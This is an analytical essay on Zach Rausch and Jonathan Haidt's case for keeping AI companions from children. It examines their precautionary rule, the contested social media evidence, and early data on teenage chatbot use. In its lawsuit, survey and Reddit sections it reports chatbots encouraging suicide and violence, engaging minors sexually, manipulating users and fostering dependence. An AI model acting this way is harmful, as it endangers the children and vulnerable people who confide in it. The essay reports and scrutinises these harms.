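# Zach Rausch's case for limiting children's use of AI companions before the evidence is conclusive

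## Who Zach Rausch is and what he argues

Zach Rausch is a researcher at New York University's Stern School of Business who studies how digital technology affects children and adolescents. Since August 2025, he and the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt have argued that adults should keep children away from AI companions now, before scientists agree on whether these products do harm. In their view, society let social media spread through childhood for more than a decade before acting, and is about to do the same with chatbots.

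Rausch was the lead researcher for Haidt's *The Anxious Generation* (2024), a bestseller that attributes much of the rise in teenage anxiety, depression and self-harm since the early 2010s to smartphones and social media. The author note to Haidt and Rausch's *Social Media Companies Harm Young People* describes him as a senior research scientist and Haidt's chief researcher. Haidt's research group at Stern, the Tech and Society Lab, lists him as its managing director. According to the Child Mind Institute, he previously worked at the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns against manipulative product design. He and Haidt write and edit After Babel, the newsletter where most of the argument about AI has appeared. They sign most of that argument together, so only a small part is Rausch's alone.

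### What counts as an AI companion

An AI companion is a chatbot designed or used to act as a friend, confidant or romantic partner. Some are apps, and others are built into dolls and stuffed animals. In *First We Gave AI Our Tasks. Now We're Giving It Our Hearts*, Mandy McLean cites a study of 1,006 adult users of Replika, a typical companion app. The users, mostly students, treated it as a friend, a therapist and an intellectual mirror, often all at once. Replika's website shows a sample conversation in which a user asks the bot whether it is conscious and it replies, "I am."

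The guest authors on After Babel define AI companions differently. McLean, an AI developer and former high school teacher, means apps that simulate a relationship, which she distinguishes from general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In *We Are Rushing Into the Same Mistakes We Made With Social Media*, Gaia Bernstein, a law professor at Seton Hall, defines them by their features: a human voice, simulated consciousness, steady praise, and unprompted messages. She wants regulators to cover any bot with such features, including ChatGPT and Google's Gemini.

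Haidt and Rausch don't define "AI companion," and one of their gravest examples, a young man's final conversation before suicide, took place on ChatGPT. A parent who wants to follow their advice can fairly easily keep Replika off a twelve-year-old's phone, but will find it much harder to stop the child from confiding in the program that helps with homework.

### From open questions to firm advice

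The argument took shape in August 2025 as a series of guest essays, each with an introduction by the editors. Haidt and Rausch both signed the first introduction, which ran above McLean's essay on 6 August. They admit that nobody yet knows how AI companions will shape emotional development, but list what they believe social media has taught them. They say they know what companies do with unregulated access to children, and that business models that maximize engagement (users' time and attention) lead to widespread addiction. They add that children need a great deal of time with friends in person, and that enthusiasm about present benefits can blind people to long-term damage, especially around puberty.

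Haidt and Rausch infer the danger of AI companions from the industry's "terrible" record with social media, not from findings about chatbots. They also argue for acting soon, because limits are hard to impose once a product is entrenched in childhood and in business. AI companions are not yet that entrenched, but Haidt and Rausch write that social media is, even though most parents and half of all teenagers see it as harmful and wish it did not exist.

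Their second joint introduction, of 14 August, is more tentative. It precedes *Artificial Intimacy*, in which the computer scientists Lerman and Chu describe more than 30,000 snippets of chatbot conversation that users had posted on Reddit. Haidt and Rausch leave open whether AI friends, therapists and sex partners will rescue young people from loneliness or make them even more solitary, and whether such relationships will build or warp their social skills. But they say the rise of artificial intimacy is likely to be "a turning point for humanity", and they treat it as a sudden acceleration of a drift from real to virtual life that began in the 1980s.

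Rausch alone signed the third introduction, a single paragraph above Bernstein's essay of 20 August. He writes that the first two posts "established the numerous risks that AI companions pose to adolescents", and that lawmakers can and should apply the legislative lessons of social media to the new platforms. Two weeks earlier he had signed a text that called the effects unknown. The statements are compatible, since a risk can be real while its size is unknown. Still, "established" is a strong word for the evidence in the two essays, which consisted of McLean's own trials of the apps, several lawsuits, studies mostly of adults, and conversations that Reddit users had shared because they found them striking.

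Rausch also spoke briefly about AI without Haidt that month, in *Understanding Kids, Smartphones and Social Media*, a podcast of the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL). He called social media "our first contact with AI" and generative chatbots such as Character.ai the second. He did not elaborate, but presumably he meant the algorithms that choose what each user of a social platform sees. If so, social media and AI companions are successive uses of the same technology, which makes social media a closer precedent than an ordinary analogy would be.

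### The essay of 24 November 2025

Haidt and Rausch brought these pieces together in After Babel's *Don't Give Your Child Any AI Companions*, which carries both bylines. It appeared shortly before the holiday shopping season and reprinted extracts from five guest essays. They do not number their steps, but the reasoning comes to this:

1. Society missed the window to protect children from social media. Adults were in awe of the products, did not recognize the harms as they occurred, and had no way of knowing about the delayed ones.
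2. The conditions for that mistake are back. Some of the same companies now build and promote AI companions, and engagement is still the business model.
3. Scientific consensus on harms of this kind often takes decades to arrive.
4. Adults should therefore presume that a new technology which radically alters childhood is harmful until someone shows that it is safe, and should stay alert for early evidence of harm.
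5. AI companions are such a technology. They will replace the human relationships that children need, and nobody has shown that they are safe.

Conclusion: parents should give their children no AI companions and no AI toys.

The argument depends mostly on the precautionary rule in step 4. Steps 1 to 3 give reasons to adopt the rule, and step 5 applies it to a case. A reader who accepts the rule doesn't need proof that AI companions hurt anyone, because the rule moves the burden of proof from critics to makers.

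The first step depends on a causal claim about social media that other researchers dispute. Haidt and Rausch (2026) have since defended it with seven lines of evidence in a chapter of the World Happiness Report. Rausch told Greenfield (2024), in *Is teen social media use a crisis or moral panic?*, that "maybe we're somewhat wrong" about how much of the past decade's change the technology explains, but he insisted that the claim that it produced a substantial increase in anxiety, depression and self-harm was on "very strong footing".

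McLean describes the business model in more detail than the November essay does. Companion apps earn money partly through subscriptions. Free users run into delays, message limits and lapses in the bot's memory, which grow more annoying as their attachment deepens, until paying to remove them seems worth it. Character.ai reported sessions of about 29 minutes soon after its launch, and an average of more than two hours on the platform once a user had sent a first message. Social media companies mostly sell advertising, but both kinds of company gain when a child stays longer. In the podcast, Rausch attributed this more to incentives than to malice. He said companies do not necessarily intend to feed teenagers' anxieties, but end up doing so because that holds attention.

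Haidt and Rausch assert, without giving reasons, that consensus takes decades. Rausch had given two reasons in the interview with Greenfield, when he was talking only about social media. The decisive experiment would assign one group of children to one kind of childhood and a second group to another, which he called "completely unethical", and the platforms change every year. Both reasons apply to chatbots at least as well. But they create a problem for the precautionary rule, because an experiment too unethical to run cannot prove either harm or safety. Haidt and Rausch do not say what evidence would satisfy them, how many years of it they would want, or who should judge it, so "until demonstrated to be safe" could in practice mean never.

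The rule is also stricter than the standard Rausch had used a year earlier. He told Greenfield that social media could be unsafe for children even if it had played no part in a national mental health crisis, and he compared it with consumer products that kill 50 children a year, "that we immediately take off the market". Those products are withdrawn after children have died, but under the November rule, parents withhold the product before anyone has counted injuries.

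The essay does include evidence of injury. Haidt and Rausch point to chatbots that have engaged in sexualized exchanges with minors or encouraged suicidal young people to kill themselves, and to an internal Meta policy that allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. They make two arguments, both in their subtitle: some dangers are already clear, and others will stay unknown for many years. A company could address the first without addressing the second. For example, better filters might end sexual roleplay with thirteen-year-olds, but they wouldn't resolve the worry that a child with a patient, flattering, always available friend may never learn to get along with a difficult one.

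That worry is about displacement, meaning that time with a device or chatbot replaces time and relationships with people. In August Haidt and Rausch asked whether AI friends would relieve loneliness or deepen it, but in November they wrote, "We can be confident that these chatbots will replace — not augment" the relationships children need. In a footnote to the same essay, they call the research "very sparse" and acknowledge that several short-term studies found benefits, including less loneliness. Their confidence comes from reasoning that a chatbot can imitate friendship but cannot be a friend, that it has no feelings or shame, and that its makers built it to keep people engaged. Even if all of that is true, the forecast could be wrong for some children, such as those with few friends to displace. The rule requires only that the technology would radically alter childhood, and a defender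 of the essay could rely on that weaker claim.

### The friendly aliens

Haidt and Rausch also give a reason for caution that does not depend on social media. They write that nobody can fully explain why chatbots behave as they do. A language model develops as it takes in vast quantities of training data, whereas programmers specify the behaviour of a video game or a spreadsheet line by line. The model behaves in unexpected ways and may answer the same question differently each time.

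If intelligent aliens landed tomorrow and seemed at first to have come to help, would parents send their children off to play with them right away? Would they let their teenagers form romantic and sexual relationships with them? Or would they keep their children away until they were highly confident that the aliens were safe?

Haidt and Rausch use the story to argue that most people already hold something like the precautionary rule. People who met a strange intelligence would first want assurance that it was safe, rather than ask a worried neighbour to prove that it was dangerous. Friendliness would not be enough, since a harmful visitor could be friendly too. Haidt and Rausch suggest that if this is the right attitude to aliens, it is also the right one to a machine whose workings are nearly as obscure.

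The comparison is effective partly because it leaves things out. Nobody depends on the aliens yet, so keeping children away from them seems to deprive them of nothing, whereas some lonely teenagers say they already get comfort from a chatbot. People also know much more about chatbots than about aliens, including who makes them and how the makers earn money. All language models are opaque, which counts against an AI tutor or a translation tool as much as against Replika, yet Haidt and Rausch tell parents to refuse only companions and toys. Intimacy distinguishes these products from the others, and the question about romantic attachment introduces it into the story.

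### Advice to parents and demands for law

The November essay ends with advice to parents: "DO NOT GIVE YOUR CHILDREN ANY AI COMPANIONS OR TOYS." It recommends toys, sporting equipment and experiences that strengthen in-person relationships. The sentence with the warning begins with "my message to parents", although Rausch and Haidt both signed the essay. In a later joint introduction to a chapter by the historian David Courtwright, they write "I (Jon)" where Haidt speaks for himself. The November essay has no such marker, so the warning cannot safely be attributed to either man alone.

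Haidt and Rausch say that "we" must set clear boundaries on children's digital lives without waiting for full scientific agreement. Those boundaries could be household rules, school policies or laws. They don't propose a bill or a minimum age, and they write of toddlers, children and teens without saying at what age someone stops counting as a child.

Rausch most clearly supports legislation on AI companions in his introduction of 20 August, where he says lawmakers should apply the lessons of social media. He doesn't endorse a particular measure there. The five regulatory approaches in the essay that follows, which range from a duty of care to a minimum age, are Bernstein's, and the call for age restrictions is McLean's.

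Rausch was more specific with NCSL, but about phones and social media. He asked state legislators for phone-free schools, age minimums with real age verification, and design codes that would make accounts private by default, for example. He also praised Australia's decision to raise the age for social media accounts to 16. His main reason for involving the law was that teenagers feel trapped on the platforms. They stay because their friends are there, and many would prefer that everyone leave together. This reason applies poorly to AI companions, because a girl who gives up Replika doesn't risk losing touch with her classmates, as she might if she gave up Instagram. A case for legislating on companions needs another basis, such as the companies' incentives or the difficulty parents have in seeing what a child tells a chatbot in private.

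Since November 2025 Haidt and Rausch have added little on AI companions. Their joint introduction to Courtwright's chapter, which After Babel published on 8 June 2026, uses his term "limbic capitalism" for industries that profit by driving people to overconsume products that reward the brain. They write that they "know for certain" that AI will supercharge it, because AI companies must earn back enormous sums for their investors. This argument strengthens the point about business models but does not specifically address children's chatbots. In October 2026, according to After Babel, Rausch and Haidt introduced the Tech and Society Lab as a research program that "keeps pace with technology". Most of their other joint posts that year returned to social media and the evidence that it harms young people.

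## What the social media precedent shows

Rausch's argument about AI companions starts from the claim that waiting to limit children's use of social media was a serious mistake. This is true only if social media harmed children and earlier limits could have prevented much of the harm. Most of the dispute is about whether social media harmed them. Haidt and Rausch (2026) make their fullest case that it did in *Social media is harming adolescents*, their chapter of the World Happiness Report, an annual ranking of countries by well-being.

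### Two questions and a standard of proof

Haidt and Rausch divide the dispute over social media into two questions. The product safety question is whether social media is reasonably safe for the children and adolescents who use it. By "safe" they mean that ordinary use neither puts young people at substantially higher risk of mental health problems nor regularly exposes them to serious direct harms, such as bullying or sexual blackmail. Ordinary use is heavy, with the average American teenager spending nearly five hours a day on social media, including YouTube. The historical trends question is whether the spread of social media in the early 2010s was a major cause of the rise in adolescent depression, anxiety and self-harm that followed in many Western countries.

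The product safety question is easier to answer because researchers can survey and experiment on today's users, but they can't repeat 2012 under different conditions. In *Mountains of Evidence*, posted on After Babel in January 2026, Haidt and Rausch add that only the safety question is urgent, since parents and legislators have to decide now whether to let children use the product.

Haidt and Rausch also ask for less proof than a scientist might. They ask readers to judge as jurors in a civil trial do, by the preponderance of the evidence, meaning whether the claim is more likely true than false. Criminal courts demand proof beyond a reasonable doubt because convicting an innocent person is much worse than acquitting a guilty one. Haidt and Rausch think wrongly clearing social media would be a worse error than wrongly blaming it.

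Haidt had made this complaint on his own in 2023. The statistician Aaron Brown had written that he didn't trust any area of research in which the odds ratios were below 3, so a finding that heavy users had twice the odds of depression would not have persuaded him. In *Why Some Researchers Think I'm Wrong About Social Media and Mental Illness*, Haidt replied that critics were demanding the criminal standard for a decision about product safety. Haidt and Rausch object to how much evidence critics require, but they don't propose acting without any. In After Babel's *The Case Against Social Media* (April 2026), they say that there is "abundant scientific evidence of causation".

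This makes the case against social media quite different from the one against AI companions. In a footnote to the chapter, Haidt and Rausch say the precautionary principle sets an even lower standard than the civil one, because it requires only credible evidence that harm is possible. Their precautionary rule for AI companions sets a still lower standard, because it presumes the products are harmful until someone shows they are safe. A reader could accept all their claims about Instagram and still reject that rule.

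### Testimony from users, adults and companies

Haidt and Rausch call the first three of the seven lines of evidence "testimony." The first is surveys of young people. In a Pew Research Center survey, 25% of American teenage girls said social media harms their mental health, and 50% said it hurts their sleep. Haidt and Rausch also worked with the Harris Poll to ask Americans aged 18 to 27 which products they wished had never been invented. X was named by 50%, TikTok by 47%, and Instagram by a third, but Netflix by only 17%.

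Teenagers also report benefits from social media, with 74% in the Pew survey saying that it makes them feel more connected to their friends' lives. Haidt and Rausch argue that this is irrelevant to safety because teenagers would also report benefits from alcohol. But when the two asked parents the same question about regret, only 9% wished that bicycles had never been invented, although bicycles injure many children. Bicycles would fail a safety test that counted only harms, but parents presumably accept the injuries because of what children gain from riding.

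The second line of evidence is what parents, teachers and clinicians report. In the Harris survey, 62% of parents wished TikTok had never existed, and the same share said this of guns. In a survey of 2,889 American educators, 84% said social media contributes to students' mental health problems, though 92% blamed a lack of parental involvement. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, surveyed more than 1,000 clinicians, and 78% said social media worsens depressive disorders in their patients.

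Haidt and Rausch argue that such beliefs are evidence of causation. People can't tell what gave them cancer, but they can often tell which food gives them a rash, because the reaction comes quickly and they can see it recur. They say the effects of social media are more like the rash. This is plausible for a girl who feels worse about her body after half an hour on Instagram, but much less plausible for a depression that develops over years, which is the harm critics mostly dispute.

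The third line of evidence is internal company documents. Haidt and Rausch have catalogued dozens of Meta's own studies, which became public through whistleblowers and lawsuits. In one, Arturo Béjar, then at Instagram, surveyed more than 200,000 users about bad experiences. Among those aged 13 to 15, 13% had received unwanted sexual advances on the platform in the previous seven days, and 10.8% had been bullied. Meta says the lawsuits rely on "cherry-picked quotes", according to Platformer's *What a big study of teens says about social media*.

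Haidt and Rausch extrapolate from the first figure to 5.7 million American adolescents in any given week, but their calculation, 13% of 39 million, gives about 5.1 million. The 13% also comes from Instagram users aged 13 to 15, while the 39 million are aged 10 to 19 and use any platform. Even a much smaller number would be terrible, though, and Haidt and Rausch know of no researcher who denies that these direct harms reach millions of adolescents a year. This is the strongest part of their case because it doesn't depend on establishing what causes depression.

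### Four kinds of study on depression and anxiety

The other four lines are academic research, mostly on whether heavy use causes depression and anxiety. Cross-sectional studies compare people at a single point in time. In one study of 10,904 British 14-year-olds, those who used social media for five or more hours a day were about twice as likely to meet the criteria for depression as those who used it for less than one hour. For girls the ratio was 2.65. Such a comparison can't show whether the heavy use or the depression came first.

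Longitudinal studies follow the same people over time, so they can at least show the order of events. Haidt and Rausch cite a study of 6,595 Americans aged 12 to 15, in which heavy social media use predicted later increases in symptoms such as anxiety and depression. They acknowledge that some studies also find that unhappy teenagers go on to use social media more.

Reduction experiments, which randomly assign some participants to cut their social media use and compare them with others who don't, come closest to proving causation. In one trial, 220 distressed people aged 17 to 25 either limited themselves to an hour a day for three weeks or kept to their usual habits. Those who cut down became less depressed and less anxious, and slept better. A pooled analysis of 32 such trials, with 5,544 participants, found improvements of 0.19 standard deviations in depression, 0.28 in anxiety and 0.22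 in well-being.

These effects are small by the usual conventions, but Haidt and Rausch argue they would matter across a whole population. They take a well-being scale with a mean of 51 and a standard deviation of 7, on which a score below 41 indicates probable depression. If scores follow a bell curve, about 7.6% of people fall below 41. Raising everyone's score by 0.22 standard deviations would reduce that share to about 5%, a drop of roughly a third. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that everyone benefits equally, including the most depressed, and that a gain measured over a week or two would last. Haidt and Rausch think the effect would be larger for children going through puberty, but these trials can't show that because the participants were mostly young adults.

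Meta ran its own reduction experiment, Project Mercury, with the research firm Nielsen. In the chapter, Haidt and Rausch write that in 2020 the project asked randomly selected users to deactivate Facebook for a week. In their January After Babel post, they describe a 2019 study that asked for a month off both Facebook and Instagram, and they attribute the one-week results to pilot tests. Both accounts include Meta's summary that people who quit for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and compared themselves less with others. Haidt and Rausch don't say how many people took part or how large the differences were. Meta's leaders shut the project down and, as TechSpot reported, attributed the results to negative press about social media. The objection has some force, since participants knew they had quit and may have expected to feel better. It applies equally to the academic trials.

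Facebook opened to American colleges in stages between 2004 and 2006, which created a natural experiment. Researchers used this timing in place of random assignment, comparing changes in students' mental health at colleges that had just received Facebook with changes at colleges still waiting for it. Symptoms of mental illness rose soon after Facebook arrived. Haidt and Rausch report the direction of the effect but not its size, and they concede that Facebook was then a text-based site that students used on desktop computers.

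Most of the other natural experiments track the arrival of broadband. In Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States, researchers found that mental health worsened afterwards, especially among young women and girls. Haidt and Rausch found one study with the opposite result, in which broadband in the United States improved well-being and reduced suicides between 2000 and 2008. They note that the researchers credited better local economies. But if broadband can affect mental health by bringing jobs, the harm in the other studies may also have come from something other than social media, such as pornography or late-night gaming.

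### The critics' case and the replies

Candice Odgers, a developmental psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, is the best-known critic. She has followed thousands of 10-to-14-year-olds in studies that began in 2008. In her *Nature* review of *The Anxious Generation*, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation quotes at length, she writes that hundreds of researchers have looked for large effects and found "a mix of no, small and mixed associations". Where use and depression are linked over time, she says, it is because troubled teenagers turn to social media more, not because social media makes them depressed. In an April 2026 TED talk, described in Platformer's *Why social media bans are gaining steam*, she said the real crisis is distress among adults. Overdose deaths among American parents more than doubled between 2011 and 2021, and a caregiver's mental health is among the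 strongest predictors of a child's.

Haidt and Rausch reply that the three studies Odgers cited in *Nature* do not support her claim about the direction of causation. One did not measure time on social media, another did not find that distress predicted later use, and the third found this only for girls, along with some evidence of harm from social media use. Their argument is stronger than hers on that point. They have no comparable answer to a different objection from her talk, that no study has tested whether removing social media improves teenagers' mental health. Trials on young adults suggest that it might, but one student giving up Instagram for two weeks is a poor model of a whole school that never had it. The belief that earlier limits would have spared children depression therefore rests on extrapolation.

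The largest recent study with a null result comes from the University of Manchester, where Qiqi Cheng and colleagues surveyed 25,600 British pupils, aged roughly 12 to 15, once a year from 2021 to 2023. They compared each child with his or her own usual level, so that differences between anxious and calm children would not be mistaken for an effect of social media. When children used social media more than was usual for them, their emotional symptoms were no worse a year later. Platformer pointed out that a yearly questionnaire could miss a few bad months between surveys, and that this one recorded hours but not whether a girl was watching dances or pro-anorexia videos. Cheng and Humphrey wrote that banning social media for under-16s was unlikely to affect mental health in the long term, which is more than their data can support. Haidt and Rausch acknowledge the null result in a footnote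 and say they have requested the data and code. They offer no explanation for it, and it counts against their statement that the longitudinal evidence is "clear and consistent".

A more famous number comes from a 2019 study by Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski of more than 350,000 adolescents in Britain and the United States. Digital technology use explained 0.4% of the variation in their well-being, about as much as eating potatoes did. The share of variation explained is the square of the correlation, so 0.4% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06. Haidt objects that the figure covers all digital technology, including television, and combines boys with girls. When he and the psychologist Jean Twenge reanalysed the data for girls' social media use, with outcomes closer to depression and anxiety, they found a correlation of about 0.20, which explains 4% of the variation. He adds that Orben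 later put the correlation between social media use and well-being at 0.10 to 0.15 for both sexes together.

This reply shows that the potato comparison is misleading. But in the same reanalysis, the association for boys was about 0.04, or almost nothing. The evidence on depression is therefore mainly about girls, and a case for protecting boys has to rely more on direct harms such as sexual blackmail.

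EFF accuses legislators of treating unsettled science as settled, at the expense of young people's rights to speech and privacy. It cites a study of 100,000 adolescents in which moderate users had better well-being than both non-users and the heaviest users. The heaviest users' lower well-being fits what Haidt and Rausch say. They could attribute the non-users' lower well-being to being cut off from friends who are online, but the same pattern would appear if moderate use were good for people. EFF overstates its case when it says that research has "consistently disproven" a link between social media and poor mental health. Odgers claims only that the associations are small and mixed.

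The critics are in a stronger position on the historical trends question. A 2024 review by the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine did not support the conclusion that social media had changed adolescent health at the population level, as Techdirt's *Free Speech Experts* notes. Haidt and Rausch reply that the same review documents various harms to individuals. They concede that their evidence, even taken together, falls short of proof on whether social media did much to worsen teenagers' mental health after 2010. They still answer yes, because they think harm on this scale makes it "plausible and likely" that smartphones and social media caused a substantial part of the decline. Jeff Hancock, a Stanford researcher and friendly opponent, believes that social media harms some teenagers but is only one of many causes of the crisis. In Haidt, Hancock and Lim (2026), *What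 if Social Media Companies Competed on Safety, Like Car Companies?*, he and Haidt restate that disagreement and jointly call for better data on harms.

Court documents released in October 2026 show that Meta tried to stir up academics against Haidt. This is a reason to distrust Meta, but not Haidt's critics as a group. The researcher danah boyd says in *No one paid me to disagree with Jonathan Haidt* (2026) that many of the scholars who disagree with him knew nothing about the effort.

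### The moral panic charge and the selection objection

Some critics regard the alarm as a moral panic, or public fear out of proportion to the threat. In *Panic First, Evidence Later* (2026), Grimes and Ohakpougwu list this among six criticisms from researchers in the field. On The Law Bytes Podcast (2026), Sara Grimes, a professor at McGill University, also made this criticism of proposed bans on AI chatbots for children.

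Rausch told Greenfield in 2024 that researchers who remember the panics over comic books and video games have "a justified skepticism". But he said this time "really is different", because phones, unlike television, changed how children relate to everyone around them. In the chapter, he and Haidt add that the press drove the panic over comic books in the 1950s, whereas today's parents are reacting to changes they see in their own children. But some parents in the 1950s presumably also thought they could see how comics were affecting their children.

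The most direct reply is After Babel's *The Many Lines of Evidence That Social Media is Not Safe For Teens*, which Rausch and Haidt wrote with Nathan Witkin and Carmen Lim in September 2026. According to its subtitle, it shows readers how to answer people "who still claim that this is all just a moral panic". The four writers open with academic studies, testimony from hundreds of bereaved parents and thousands of internal company documents, which they say have together shaped an emerging public consensus. This is a reasonable way to defend the alarm about social media in particular, because nobody had documents from inside the comic book industry in which employees compared their product to a drug, as two Meta researchers did with Instagram.

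It doesn't answer the selection objection, though. Haidt and Rausch chose social media as their precedent because they believe it turned out badly. A single case picked for its outcome can't show how often early alarms about new media are right. That would require listing the alarms people have raised, including those over comic books, television and video games, and counting how many proved justified. Haidt and Rausch have not published such a count.

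In 2023 Haidt defended his record by listing his earlier warnings about political polarization, political uniformity in universities and overprotective parenting, and wrote, "I don't think I've rung any demonstrably false alarms yet." This was his own assessment, and none of those warnings concerned a new medium. He also argued that a false alarm does little harm, but that doesn't address how often false alarms happen.

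The lack of a count of how earlier panics turned out matters little for social media, because there is now enough direct evidence to judge it. But almost none of that evidence existed when children were first getting smartphones. The Meta studies that Haidt and Rausch catalogue date from 2018 onwards, and the public saw none of them until 2021. A careful parent in 2012 who applied the civil standard would probably have allowed Instagram. Haidt and Rausch want today's parents to refuse AI companions at a similarly early stage, when it can be hard to tell a sound alarm from a false one.

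## What is known about AI companions and children

In a footnote to their November 2025 essay in After Babel, Haidt and Rausch call the research "very sparse" and add that no study has shown durable or long-term effects. They cite as evidence of harm one major study of companion use and well-being, Reddit posts by teenagers who struggle to control their use, and collections of shared chats, some of them abusive. They also acknowledge short-term benefits, including less loneliness and, in a small number of reports, less depression or suicidal thinking.

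They give the benefits little weight because researchers usually compared the chatbot with watching YouTube or being alone, not with human company, and mostly studied therapy-style or task-oriented bots rather than the immersive companions that many minors use. The first objection is sound when a chatbot replaces an evening with friends. But a sixteen-year-old panicking about an exam at midnight may have nobody to talk to, and then YouTube is a fair comparison.

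Researchers have published much more since then, including a year-long study and an experiment in which people gave up chatbots for two weeks. Nearly all the stronger work is on adults. The main surveys of minors start at age nine or thirteen, although the November essay also warns parents against AI toys. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) mentions stuffed animals that use a language model to talk to children as young as three.

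### How many teenagers use them

Haidt and Rausch quote a survey by Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that advises families on media. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025) reports that in April and May 2025, 72% of a nationally representative sample of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 said they had used an AI companion at least once, 52% said they used one at least a few times a month, and 13% said they used one daily. The questionnaire defined AI companions as digital friends or characters for conversations that feel personal and meaningful. Its instructions excluded homework helpers but included ChatGPT or Claude if respondents used it as a companion.

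Jacqueline Nesi, who studies teenagers and technology, suspects that some respondents counted any chatbot, which could have slightly inflated the figures, according to Spark & Stitch Institute's *New Data Reveals How and Why Teens Are Turning to AI Companions*. Other surveys suggest that the figures are more than slightly inflated. Florida Atlantic University's *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily* describes a national survey of 3,466 teenagers of the same ages, in which only 60.2% had ever used a conversational chatbot of any kind. In March 2026, Common Sense Media itself asked 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 about AI in general. According to its report, *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), 71% of those aged 13 to 15 and 77% of those aged 16 and 17 had used a chatbot. Given these rates for chatbots in general, it is hard to believe that 72% had used a companion a year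 earlier.

A better figure for Rausch's argument is the 33% of teenagers who told Robb and Mann that they used AI companions for some social purpose. This includes 18% who practised conversation, 12% who wanted emotional support, 9% who treated the companion as a friend and 8% who used it for romance or flirting. Although more teenagers, 46%, saw it as a tool or program, a third of American teenagers is several million people.

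### What teenagers report

Haidt and Rausch present seven lines of evidence against social media, the first of which is young people's own testimony. For AI companions, this is the only line for which researchers have collected data from large samples of minors.

In the Florida Atlantic University survey, 47.1% of chatbot users reported at least one of 13 harmful experiences. Nearly a third said a chatbot had asked for personal information in a way that made them uncomfortable, and 23% said they had felt manipulated or pressured. Between 13% and 19% said a chatbot had encouraged things such as illegal acts, risky activities or self-harm. Thirteen-year-olds reported several of these harms more often than older teenagers did.

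But the answers seem to depend heavily on how researchers ask. In the same survey, 60.1% of chatbot users gave friendship as a motive, while 9% of all teenagers told Robb and Mann that they used a companion as a friend. In 2026, 17% of young chatbot users told Common Sense Media that a chatbot had at some point shown or told them something that wasn't OK or wasn't meant for their age. That question is narrower than a list of 13 harms, so the two results don't contradict each other, but neither can be taken as the rate at which chatbots harm children.

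Researchers at Drexel University studied 318 Reddit posts about overreliance on Character.ai by users who gave their age as 13 to 17. Drexel's *Teens Are Becoming Concerned About Their Attachment to AI Chatbots* reports that they found all six of the usual components of behavioural addiction. Teenagers felt bad about their use but wanted to continue (conflict), grew attached to bots in place of people (salience), needed more and more time with them (tolerance), and felt sad or anxious without them (withdrawal). They turned to the bots to lift their mood, and tried to stop but came back (relapse). About a quarter of the posts suggested that the writer used the app for emotional or psychological support.

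The researchers picked posts about overreliance, so they can describe dependence but not say how common it is. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), another analysis of Reddit discussions relevant to teenagers, sorts them into 53 topics under seven themes. One theme is emotional support, but the discussions also describe dependence and replacing people with bots.

Interview findings are similarly mixed. Caroline Figueroa and collaborators at Hopelab and Stanford spoke to 48 people aged 14 to 22 about using chatbots for emotional support. One girl said she was becoming so reliant on AI that it was "kind of unhealthy". A young woman thought that without AI she might be more comfortable speaking up about her feelings, instead of hiding "behind a robot". A 16-year-old boy objected to a complete ban because it "gets rid of all of the positives".

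RAND's *Teens Are Turning to Chatbots for Mental Health Help* (2026), written by a researcher who worked on a study in *JAMA Pediatrics*, reports that the share of young people who use chatbots for mental health advice rose from about one in eight to about one in five in a single year. These figures show how many young people would be affected if the advice is bad or if they lost access to it, but not whether the advice helps.

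The Reddit excerpts that Lerman and Chu presented on After Babel come closer to showing what chatbots write. Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025) took them from screenshots posted in 2022 and 2023 for their paper *Illusions of Intimacy*. The bots consistently mirrored the user's emotions, including hostile ones. In their essay, Lerman and Chu add that more than a quarter of the dialogues contained serious harm, such as harassment, graphic sexual content or references to self-harm, and that the bots often played along.

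The dialogues show what the bots of 2022 and 2023 could do, but users chose which excerpts to post, so a quarter of posted excerpts could be a tiny share of all conversations. The typical excerpt is only five turns long, and some of the abuse came from the users. The researchers didn't know anyone's age. They inferred that companion users tend to be young and male from the other Reddit forums where those users were active.

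### Lawsuits and company documents

The second line of evidence, from parents, teachers and clinicians, is thin for AI companions. Surveys have gathered the views of thousands of educators and clinicians on social media, but nothing comparable exists for AI companions. One reason may be that adults see little of how children use them. In the 2026 Common Sense Media survey, only 33% of the children who had encountered something inappropriate from a chatbot had told a trusted adult.

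The most detailed testimony from parents is in lawsuits. McLean recounts the case of Sewell Setzer, a boy from Florida who began using Character.ai shortly after he turned 14 and died by suicide in February 2024. He had become deeply attached to a bot that played a romantic partner. According to the lawsuit, his mental health declined sharply after he started using the app. He became withdrawn, stopped playing basketball and fell asleep in class. His parents took him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety, but they learned about the relationship only when they found the transcripts after his death. Two Texas families have also sued. One family's 17-year-old autistic son became isolated and violent after a companion encouraged him to consider killing his parents. The other family's 11-year-old daughter had used the app since she was nine and encountered hypersexualized content.

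These cases are good evidence that severe harm can occur around a product that children could easily get. They can't show how often it happens, because conversations that end well don't lead to lawsuits, and McLean herself calls the cases "tragic and relatively rare". They also don't establish the cause. A lawsuit gives one side's account, and a boy who is becoming depressed may retreat to a chatbot for the same reasons that he gives up basketball. The same caution applies to reports of lives saved. In a survey of adult Replika users that Chu and colleagues cite, 3% credited the bot with relieving suicidal thoughts, but nobody knows what would have happened without it.

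Internal company documents, the third line of evidence, also tell us little so far. The main one is Meta's policy on romantic chats with children. In one example, which After Babel reprinted, a chatbot is allowed to call every inch of a shirtless eight-year-old "a masterpiece". The policy is damning about Meta's judgment, but it shows only what the company was willing to permit. No one has yet published a companion company's internal survey of what has happened to its users, like the ones Meta conducted on Instagram.

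### Studies of loneliness and well-being

AI companions and social media differ most in the four academic lines of evidence. Cross-sectional studies are the most common, and they include the major study in Haidt and Rausch's footnote. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.ai. The 11.8% who gave companionship as their main reason for using it had lower well-being than the others, especially if they used it intensively or told it a lot about themselves. Haidt and Rausch leave out the study's finding that more intensive use in general was associated with higher well-being.

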